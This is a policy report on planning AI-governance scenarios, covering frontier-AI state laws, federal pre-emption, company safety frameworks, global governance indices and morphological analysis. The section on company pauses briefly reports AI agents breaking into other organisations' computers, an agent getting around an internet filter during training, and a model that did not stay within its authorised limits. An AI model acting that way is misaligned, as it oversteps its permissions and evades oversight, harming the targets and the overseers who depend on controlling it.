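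**A bloc bargains with its rival.** The two sides keep their separate alliances but agree on a few limits. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy new American missiles in Europe and to offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. The INF Treaty followed eight years later. The allies' unity gave the United States something to trade, but the treaty also depended on a change in Soviet policy.

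AI diplomacy in November 2026 partly followed this path. Ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Governments can therefore strengthen a bloc and talk to its rival in the same week, but the timing does not show that the bloc produced any concession.

### Where membership fits on the coordination axis

Planners should record membership of agreements on the coordination axis, with values for no common rules, agreement within an allied bloc and universal agreement. A separate membership axis would produce meaningless combinations, such as bloc membership in a world without common rules. Planners should not rank these values from low to high, because rivalry gives allies a reason to coordinate with each other but makes agreement across blocs harder. Bloc coordination may therefore increase with rivalry while universal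 coordination falls.

Four values are probably enough for most scenario work. The table applies them to the national licensing law for frontier developers from the first section.

| Coordination | What the drafters of a licensing law would face |
|---|---|
| No common rules | They must apply the law to every model sold in their country and check foreign developers themselves. |
| One allied bloc | They can accept allies' licences, but developers outside the bloc escape them. |
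| Two rival blocs | They can accept licences from their own bloc, while companies may need separate products for the other. |
| Rival powers included | They have less reason to waive the law for fear of a race, provided that both powers comply. |

The last value depends more on which countries join than on how many. In 1975 seven exporters of nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began to agree on common controls. Their group was far from universal, but it included both main rivals. An AI agreement among the few countries with frontier developers could also include the main rivals without being universal.

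The depth of an agreement deserves a separate check. The UN dialogue includes both powers but binds neither, while the Council of Europe convention would bind a group without China. A planner testing an information-sharing scheme can probably ignore this difference. But a limit on training fails without enforcement, so a planner testing one should check whether each scenario's agreement is binding and whether anyone verifies compliance.

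## State laws, federal law and company commitments

The scenarios so far have given each country a single level of domestic regulatory capacity. In the United States, this would obscure a conflict between state and federal governments. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers, while the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws. The developers also practice self-governance, which means they follow safety policies that they wrote themselves and that no government enforces.

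### Three state laws for frontier developers

California's SB 53 was the first American law written specifically for frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law, published as California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on developers of such models whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must:

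- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model
- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

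A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

These definitions leave out many serious events. When AI agents break into another company's computers but injure nobody and cause less than $1 billion in damage, the developer generally has to report it only if the model also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. It is therefore unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

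New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A large developer must file a statement of its ownership and contacts before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, and renew the statement every two years. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as published by the New York State Senate, also makes these developers pay for the office that supervises them. Unlike a licence, the filing doesn't require a developer to pass a safety test.

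Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they comply with the law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must send incident reports to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

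| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

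The fines are small for companies of this size. Even for a developer that has just reached the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

California passed two more laws in September 2026 that prepare for audits but don't require them. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how it will recognise qualified auditors, which the law calls independent verification organisations. Developers may pay these auditors, but not on terms that depend on the result (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)). AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)). Illinois will start requiring audits a year before California's register has to be ready.

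### How a state can change national practice

A developer that sells the same model across the country has little reason to follow different safety procedures in each state. If it must report an incident to Illinois within 72 hours, it gains little by waiting the 15 days California allows. An audit for Illinois would also examine the framework the company applies to models it sells everywhere. So the strictest state can raise the national standard, much as EU rules can spread to products sold outside Europe.

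This works best when one procedure can satisfy every state. California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three states. The law firm Wiley stresses the differences and calls New York's law "another unique state standard", but most of the differences it describes, such as the shorter deadline, only require a company to do more.

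Conflicting rules are harder to satisfy because extra effort can't resolve the conflict. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do so (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The industry's complaint about a patchwork of state rules is therefore more convincing for consumer services than for the three frontier laws.

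State laws can also serve as models for federal law. A bipartisan bill that two House members circulated in June 2026 used the same revenue threshold as SB 53 and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. Utah State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, told the panel in Keith's report that states can test different approaches for Congress to build on. He withdrew his AI safety bill earlier in the year but plans to reintroduce it.

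### What only Washington can do

The US Constitution forbids states from making treaties. California could sign a non-binding statement with Britain on model testing, but it could not commit the United States to a limit on training. A foreign government that wants American developers to accept such a limit still has to negotiate with the federal government.

Export controls are also federal. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write that on 23 November the Commerce Department restricted exports to seven Southeast Asian companies, including one suspected of helping to supply advanced chips to China. A state could not decide which foreign companies may buy American chips, though it could fine a developer for failing to follow the developer's own security practices.

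State officials also generally cannot supervise classified work. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, lets developers redact published documents for national security, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the Pentagon used a frontier model in a secret programme, California's regulator might know very little about it.

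A US with strict states and a passive federal government would therefore combine fairly strong domestic regulation with weak international coordination. State laws could still help a later president keep an AI agreement. California can pass incident reports to the federal government, and Illinois's audits will give developers practice at opening their records to outsiders. But a foreign partner would not learn from either how the federal government itself used AI.

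### The attempts to override state laws

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. In 2025 the Senate rejected one attempt at it, a ten-year ban on state AI rules. By March 2026 Republicans had failed twice to attach pre-emption to unrelated legislation and were planning a third attempt, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

President Trump tried to pressure the states without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the agencies were slow to act on this one. According to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, by May 2026 the Commerce Department had still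 not completed its list of such laws, which was due within 90 days.

In March the White House asked Congress to pass a law instead. It said states should not regulate how companies develop AI but could still protect children, prevent fraud and decide where data centres go (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026)).

Pressure may weaken a law even if no court strikes it down. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were suing over it. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025 after complaints from businesses, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason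 the state replaced it.

Pre-emption can come with stricter regulation, as in the House draft of June 2026. The draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. In return, large developers would have faced independent audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These duties would have been stricter than any state's, at least until both the audits and the freeze on state regulation expired.

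A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. It originally barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Lawyers call this a federal floor, as opposed to a ceiling, which would stop states from going further.

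If Congress set a seven-day deadline for incident reports as a floor, it would override California's 15-day deadline but leave the 72-hour rules in New York and Illinois in place. If it set the deadline as a ceiling, seven days would apply in every state. Whole laws are harder to compare, because a state might require faster reports than federal law but not the audits that federal law requires, and someone would have to decide whether the state's law was more protective.

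Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Democrats will control both houses from January after winning the midterm elections, but their majorities are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. Trahan's Republican co-sponsor has not yet accepted her changes, according to Lau and colleagues. The Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments, so states may pass new laws before Congress does.

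### The safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, sorted models into safety levels loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company promised to pause training or delay a release if it could not provide the safeguards for the next level. A 2024 revision allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

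Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened the promise to pause. Anthropic would no longer stop development over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). No developer has a significant lead in a close race, so the promise would not apply when competition gives companies the most reason to weaken safeguards. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, so outsiders may learn more about Anthropic's risks, but the company has promised less about what it will do when those risks are high.

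OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. The 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust these requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change publicly and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

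On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers but reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The rating limited who could use those capabilities but did not prevent the release.

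### The pauses and the White House accord

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

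On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around an internet filter during training. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

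These decisions were probably expensive, so they are better evidence of restraint than a published promise. But most followed an incident, and the companies themselves decided what to stop and when to resume. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest example, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public could use the model.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House, agreeing to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit. A company that dropped its auditor might lose customers, and from 2028 it could also face a fine under Illinois law.

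### Evidence on whether companies keep their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. Companies averaged only 17 percent on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero.

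The scores are based on what companies made public, so a zero may mean that a company protected its models but did not explain how. This matters most for security, where publishing details can help attackers. The study also measured broad promises from 2023, not the more specific safety policies of 2026. It is good evidence that outsiders could not check many of the commitments, but weaker evidence that companies broke them.

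*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* identifies the same difficulty with current policies. Developers have published quite different danger thresholds, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. The paper recommends that states verify and enforce these commitments. Better data should become available, since California must publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports in 2027 and Illinois's audits begin in 2028.

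### Replacing, preparing or weakening

So far, company policies have more clearly served as a basis for state laws than as a substitute for them. The California legislature noted that major developers already published safety frameworks, found that not all of them reported enough, and made the frameworks compulsory. Developers can comply with the law's transparency rules by including the required information in a system card, the report that many of them already publish with a new model.

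SB 53 turns part of self-governance into law by letting California fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But the developer still writes the framework, and can change it if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The risk of fines could therefore encourage companies to promise less. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, but the timing is poor evidence that the law was the cause. A $1 million fine is small for such a company, and the new condition in the pledge refers to competitors, not regulators.

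Voluntary promises could still delay legislation by making it seem unnecessary. Opponents of regulation can point to the accord of September 2026 as an example. However, OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation earlier that month, and the accord did not stop Trahan from proposing stronger rules two months later. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's SB 813, said the state was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

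Competition is a more serious threat to self-governance, because some company promises depend on rivals behaving similarly. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of wanting to keep an expensive safety test next year. If each acts on its own preference, on average 80 percent of them will keep it. If all three drop the test as soon as one does, there is only a 51 percent chance that any of them will keep it. A law requiring all three to run the test would remove the fear of being the only one to pay for it.

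Competition can occasionally push companies to be more careful. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. A company can lose staff, customers or political support if it looks less careful than its main rival. This pressure is weaker on a new developer with little reputation to lose.

### Strict companies or a strong state

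In one possible future, Congress has overridden state laws with a federal law that nobody enforces, but the leading developers still test their models thoroughly, admit outside evaluators and delay dangerous releases. The public is fairly safe as long as these companies remain in the lead and maintain these practices, but it has no legal remedy if they abandon them.

Such companies would also hold a kind of public power. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, argues that the largest technology companies already exercise "functional sovereignty" because they control computing power, data and essential infrastructure. If a developer alone decided which hospitals or governments could use its most capable model, that decision would not be under democratic control, even if the developer made it carefully.

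In the opposite future, regulators have a tough federal law, trained inspectors and the power to block a release. Reluctant developers comply with the law's wording but redact heavily, challenge inspections in court and tell staff to avoid writing down their concerns. The regulator may learn of a problem weeks after the engineers do. Whistleblower protections like those in SB 53 would be especially valuable here.

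| Event | Weak state, strict companies | Strong state, reluctant companies |
|---|---|---|
| A test reveals a dangerous capability | The developer delays the release by choice. | The regulator can block the release, if it hears about the test in time. |
| A new developer skips safety tests | Nobody can make it run them. | The law applies to it as well. |
| A rival drops its safeguards | Other companies may lower theirs. | The legal duties stay, though companies lobby to relax them. |
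| An unfamiliar risk appears | Engineers can change their tests within days. | The regulator may need months to change its rules. |

When one careless developer is enough to cause harm, a future with a strong state can be safer than one with strict companies, even if its average chance of catching a dangerous model is slightly lower. Suppose five developers each produce one dangerous model. In the future with strict companies, four developers each have a 90 percent chance of catching the danger before release and a careless fifth has a 10 percent chance, for an average of 74 percent. In the future with a strong state, regulators have a 70 percent chance of catching each one. If the chances are independent, the chance of catching all five is about 7 percent with strict companies and 17 percent with a strong state.

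### When these splits need their own axis

State and federal rules should have separate axes when the planner's decision depends on which government acts. A company deciding where to spend its compliance budget needs separate scenarios for a federal ceiling, a federal floor and no federal law. So does a governor deciding whether to hire AI inspectors, because a ceiling could leave the inspectors with little to enforce. A planner in Singapore who wants to know how safe American models will be in 2035 usually needs only a note in each scenario, such as "strict rules, mostly from the states".

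If the same planner were considering a treaty, she would also need a separate record of whether the federal government was willing to negotiate, most naturally as part of the coordination axis. Strict state laws could make American models safer while the federal government remained unwilling.

Company self-governance should never be just the low end of the domestic regulation axis. Companies in a country with weak laws may be careful or careless, and placing both cases at the same point would hide the difference. Self-governance needs its own axis when a policy relies on voluntary help from a few developers. For example, a scheme to share test results without a legal duty could succeed if companies hold themselves to strict standards and fail if they are reluctant, however strong or weak the law is.

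A note is enough when the policy works the same way for both kinds of company, or when the planner is looking so far ahead that today's corporate promises are a poor guide to the future. Adding both splits as two-way axes would turn the eight basic governance futures into 32. For the licensing law in the first section, a planner could keep the eight and ask of each whether another level of government could block the licence and whether developers would cooperate with the inspectors. If either answer changed the design of the law, she could split that scenario in two and leave the others alone.

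## Country scores and misleading global averages

A single governance axis gives the whole world one level of governance, even though one country can combine strict state laws with a passive federal government. Published indices score many countries on the same scale, but averaging those scores can give a misleading picture of the world's level. The indices measure different things, and a plain average gives Norway as much weight as the United States, home to most frontier developers.

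### What the indices score

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) scores 135 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they protect people from AI's harms. The score averages five equally weighted dimensions: inclusion, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the government's own use of AI. Within each dimension, AI policy counts for 60 percent, background conditions such as the rule of law for 30 percent, and the involvement of civil society for 10 percent. The researchers then deduct up to 10 percent if a government has used AI in ways that threaten human rights, such as mass facial recognition.

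Scores average about 35 and range from 4.04 for South Sudan to 75.26 for Norway. The United States ranks 27th with 53.34 and China 42nd with 43.58. The EU has no score of its own, but the members Adams and colleagues assessed range from 48.12 (Croatia) to 72.71 (Italy).

The United States and China score almost the same on AI policy, at 51.08 and 50.90, so the gap between their overall scores comes almost entirely from background conditions, civil society and a larger deduction for China. New Zealand ranks three places above China despite an AI policy score of only 29.94, because it scores 84.48 on background conditions. A planner who wants to measure domestic regulatory capacity should therefore start with the policy component, although even that includes points for AI literacy courses and retraining workers.

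The index also covers only national and federal policy, so California's law for frontier developers does not count toward the US score. Its evidence runs only to September 2025, before the EU could enforce its rules for general-purpose models.

The British consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which assesses how well governments are placed to adopt and govern AI (CADE, *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released*). The 2025 edition has 69 indicators in six groups: policy capacity, governance, infrastructure, public-sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. China came sixth of 195 countries with a score of 75.55 (Cruz, 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*). Figures from the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais, apparently for the same edition, put the United States first with 87.20, followed by Britain,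 France, the Netherlands and Germany. Germany's reported score is slightly below China's although it ranks higher, so one of the figures is probably wrong, but the rough order is plausible.

Readiness to use AI is different from the capacity to regulate it. A government can raise its readiness score by training civil servants, building data centres and using AI in its tax offices, even if none of its officials is allowed to inspect a frontier developer. The United States leads this index although Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety.

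The AGILE Index compares legal frameworks, institutional capacity and social safeguards in more than 40 countries, according to the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025). The index's first edition, in February 2024, covered 14. Adding countries can raise or lower an index's average even if no country changes its laws.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries on six dimensions and 22 indicators, and warns against treating the results as a ranking. Most of the countries are better prepared institutionally than in technical testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent have fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. An average across the six dimensions would hide this weakness, which matters most for laws that depend on inspections.

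Rankings also depend on who defines good governance. In July 2026 a Chinese research centre released an AI governance index that ranked the United States first and China second, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). A scenario writer could find an index to support describing Chinese governance as either strong or mediocre.

### How weighting changes the result

An invented example shows what an average can hide. Suppose four jurisdictions, A to D, hold 70, 20, 5 and 5 percent of the world's frontier computing power, and score 2, 7, 9 and 5 out of 10 for their control of AI developers. The plain mean is 5.75, which looks like the middle of a governance axis. If each score counts in proportion to computing power, the mean falls to 3.5:

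0.70 × 2 + 0.20 × 7 + 0.05 × 9 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.5

The lowest score is 2. The table compares two possible reforms.

| Summary of the four scores | At the start | A improves from 2 to 4 | C improves from 9 to 10, and D from 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 5.75 | 6.25 | 6.75 |
| Mean weighted by computing power | 3.5 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The reforms in C and D raise the plain mean twice as much as the reform in A, but they affect only a tenth of the computing power. A planner who tracked the plain mean would think the world had made more progress when C and D improved than when A did.

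National AI strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Adams and colleagues find that the average developing country covered 4.7 of their 17 policy topics in the latest edition, up from 2.5 in the previous one. These policies may help people who face unfair lending or surveillance, but few apply to the companies that train frontier models.

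A plain average of country scores can also count one law many times. Adams and colleagues recorded 76 cases in which a country gained binding rules on a topic between the two editions, and attributed 51 of them to the EU's AI Act. The Act contributed to ten topics, so it could have accounted for at most ten cases if they had scored the EU as a single jurisdiction.

### Who has the computing power

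Companies and governments do not disclose all their computing power, so national shares are estimates. Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify. China had about 15 percent, and all other countries shared the remaining 10 percent. Epoch AI thought its data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and Chinese sites may be harder to find.

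Other evidence supports the order but not the exact shares. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to AI News, but this count treats a small server room the same as a site with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. A Chinese state research institute also acknowledges that China has less AI computing power than the United States. It estimates that the United States attracted over 80 percent of the world's venture investment in computing infrastructure in 2025, according to 刘 (2026) in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*. Venture investment excludes most state spending and what large companies spend from their own profits, so this figure does not measure the US share of computing power either.

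Computing power can also be located in one country and controlled from another. When a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data centre, the Chinese government still has authority over the developer. A planner should therefore weight countries by where the chips are when considering inspections, and by where the companies are based when considering duties on developers.

Weighting can also make the world look better. If the scores that Adams and colleagues gave the United States and China are weighted by Epoch AI's shares, and other countries are left out, the mean is about 52, well above the plain average of 35. The mean rises because both countries score above average, whereas in the invented example weighting lowered it because A had the worst score. But the scores come from a broad index of rights and institutions, so they are poor evidence that either country could stop a dangerous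 release.

### Sums, weakest links and best efforts

Whether to use a mean or a minimum depends on how countries' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the main possibilities in a 1983 paper on public goods, which benefit everyone, including people who didn't help pay for them.

For some goods, the result depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Each factory that cuts its smoke, for example, makes the air a little cleaner. For others, the result depends on the weakest link. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so a higher wall elsewhere adds no protection. For a third kind, only the best single effort counts. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, the city is safe as long as one of them hits it.

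AI risks can be matched to these types, although most real risks mix them.

| How efforts combine | AI example | Summary to use | Result for A to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | Accidents in training, if each unit of computing power adds the same risk | Mean weighted by computing power | 3.5 |
| Weakest link | Release of a dangerous model that anyone can download | Lowest score among places able to build the model | 2 |
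| Best single effort | A safety test or software fix that every country can copy | Highest score | 9 |

When country scores are summed, the weights should depend on which activity causes the harm. Computing power is a suitable weight for accidents during AI training, but the number of people online would be better for AI-enabled fraud, because each country's police mainly protect its own residents.

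For a weakest-link risk, the score that matters should be the lowest among places that could cause the harm. South Sudan has the lowest score in the index by Adams and colleagues, but nobody trains frontier models there. If training becomes cheaper, more countries will belong in the calculation, and many of them have few enforceable rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places without a frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of four areas, such as risk assessment and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required model developers to undergo evaluation.

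Even the minimum can be too optimistic. Suppose each score out of 10 is the chance of stopping a dangerous model, so that A has a 20 percent chance and B has 70 percent. If each of the four jurisdictions produces one such model and the chances are independent, the chance of stopping all four is:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 6.3 percent

The minimum suggests 20 percent because it assumes that only the weakest jurisdiction can fail.

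The three types also need different amounts of international coordination. One country can produce a best-effort good without a treaty, but others benefit only if it shares the result. A government in an intense rivalry might find a serious software flaw and keep it secret for its own spies. Reducing a weakest-link risk requires cooperation from the least careful jurisdiction. On Hirshleifer's island, every resident wants to keep the sea out, whereas a country with lax AI rules may attract business that stricter countries turn away. Its neighbours may have to pay or pressure it to change.

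A scenario planner can score each jurisdiction that matters for the risk instead of using a world average. For a rule on open models, "strict in the United States, lax in China" is more useful than a global score of "medium".

### Do countries with stronger rules join more agreements?

Measuring the correlation between domestic regulation and international participation requires a separate score for each. The index by Adams and colleagues covers only domestic regulation, because it counts international commitments only where they are binding at home. Founding membership in the network of AI safety and security institutes can serve as a rough measure of international participation. The nine founding members that are countries (the tenth is the EU) average 54.5 on the index, compared with 35 for all countries.

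Much of that difference reflects wealth. The seven members that the UN classes as developed average 58, while developed countries as a whole average 55. The other two members, Kenya and Singapore, average 42, compared with 27 for developing countries. But two countries are too few to show a pattern, and Singapore is rich. Membership in the network is also a weak measure of coordination, because members share testing methods without taking on binding duties.

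The result would probably depend on which agreement is used to measure participation. EU members hold 15 of the top 20 places in the index, and none of them was among the first 29 members of the Chinese-led WAICO. A researcher using WAICO membership would therefore probably find that countries with higher scores were less likely to join.

A better estimate would use three kinds of data:

- a score for binding domestic AI rules that leaves out international commitments
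- a record of which agreements each country has signed, ratified and kept, with allied and universal agreements counted separately
- each country's income, so that researchers can compare countries of similar wealth.

Where EU members share a law or a signature, researchers should also treat them as one case. Schwab and colleagues record which domestic provisions are binding, which would help with the first kind of data, but their sample excludes the United States and China. The World Internet Conference assesses both international cooperation and domestic preparations, but it covers only 24 countries. With that sample size, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be consistent with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.75. That range includes 0.6, the break-even point for the inspection programme discussed earlier.

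Adding more countries would narrow the range, but the correlation across countries can differ from the correlation across possible futures. Rich countries may have more AI laws and more treaties only because they have more officials, in which case a new American law would not make a treaty more likely. Country data are even less useful for studying great-power rivalry, because every country faces the same relationship between the United States and China.

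## Testing combinations with morphological analysis

Morphological analysis uses structured judgment to identify which governance futures are possible. A team lists every combination of the values of several variables, then removes those that cannot occur. Comparing countries cannot identify the possible futures, because it covers only combinations that already exist. The Swiss-American astronomer Fritz Zwicky proposed the general form of morphological analysis, and the UK government and the Centre for Future Generations have both used versions of it to build AI scenarios.

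### How the method works

The team first chooses its variables and gives each a short list of values that cover all the possibilities. It lists the combinations, then checks whether each pair of values can occur together, a step called cross-consistency assessment. If a pair is impossible, so is every combination that contains it. The combinations that remain are candidates for scenarios.

*Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) shows that judging pairs of values takes far less work than judging whole combinations. Nine variables with four values each give 262,144 combinations but only 576 pairs. A tenth such variable would quadruple the number of combinations but add only 144 pairs.

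Before judging the pairs, the team has to decide which variables constrain each other directly. Two variables can seem to conflict only because both depend on a third. Ritchey warns that beginners tend to look for conflicts between every two variables, so they count some constraints twice and rule out viable futures. He rates each pair as a good fit, possible but doubtful, or impossible. He also tells teams to write down the reason for each rating as they go, because they soon forget it.

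The first attempt often exposes vague definitions, and Ritchey calls the step a "garbage detector". For example, two people might disagree about whether coordination within a bloc can survive open conflict, then discover that one is imagining a war between two blocs and the other a war between members of the same bloc.

### Reasons to rule out a pair

Ritchey distinguishes three kinds of reasons to exclude a pair: logical, empirical and normative. In a Swedish study of bomb shelters, building them only in the largest cities logically contradicted the aim of giving everyone the same quality of shelter, because the two conflict by definition. A Japanese study of disasters ruled out preventing earthquakes on empirical grounds, since nobody yet knows how to do it.

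Normative reasons concern what people should do. Swedish fire chiefs said that rescue services could supply specialised equipment to crews without proper training, but that this would be bad policy. A team can reasonably exclude such an option when planning its own strategy, but not when describing a future outside its control, because wasteful and frightening things still happen and officials need to prepare for them.

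The three kinds of reason are easy to confuse. For example, the objection that a global AI agreement "makes no sense" if governments have no capable regulators could mean that a rule nobody enforces does not count as coordination, that such governments would never reach an agreement, or that the agreement would be worthless. Only the first two are reasons to leave the combination out of a set of scenarios.

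### The governance case in 27 combinations

Suppose a team gives each governance variable three values. Domestic capacity is weak, partial or strong. Coordination is absent, limited to a bloc, or universal. Rivalry is low, managed (the powers compete but keep it within limits) or open conflict. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The team also has 27 pairs of values to judge, nine for each of the three pairs of variables.

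The team rules out universal coordination during open conflict, because powers at war with each other are unlikely to adopt and keep common AI rules. It also rules out universal coordination with weak capacity, because governments without capable regulators could not make their companies obey the rules. Each of these pairs appears in three combinations, and one combination contains both, so the team removes five and keeps 22. The table shows which levels of capacity remain.

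| Coordination | Low rivalry | Managed rivalry | Open conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Weak, partial, strong | Weak, partial, strong | Weak, partial, strong |
| Bloc | Weak, partial, strong | Weak, partial, strong | Weak, partial, strong |
| Universal | Partial, strong | Partial, strong | None |

A merged axis with three positions would include only three of these 22 futures: strong capacity with universal coordination and low rivalry, middle values on all three variables, and weak capacity with no coordination and open conflict.

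In most of the models Ritchey describes, between 1 and 10 percent of combinations remain. Here 81 percent do, partly because a model with only three variables offers few chances to exclude any. Ritchey also notes that models of the distant future often keep many combinations, because it is hard to rule out developments that far ahead with confidence.

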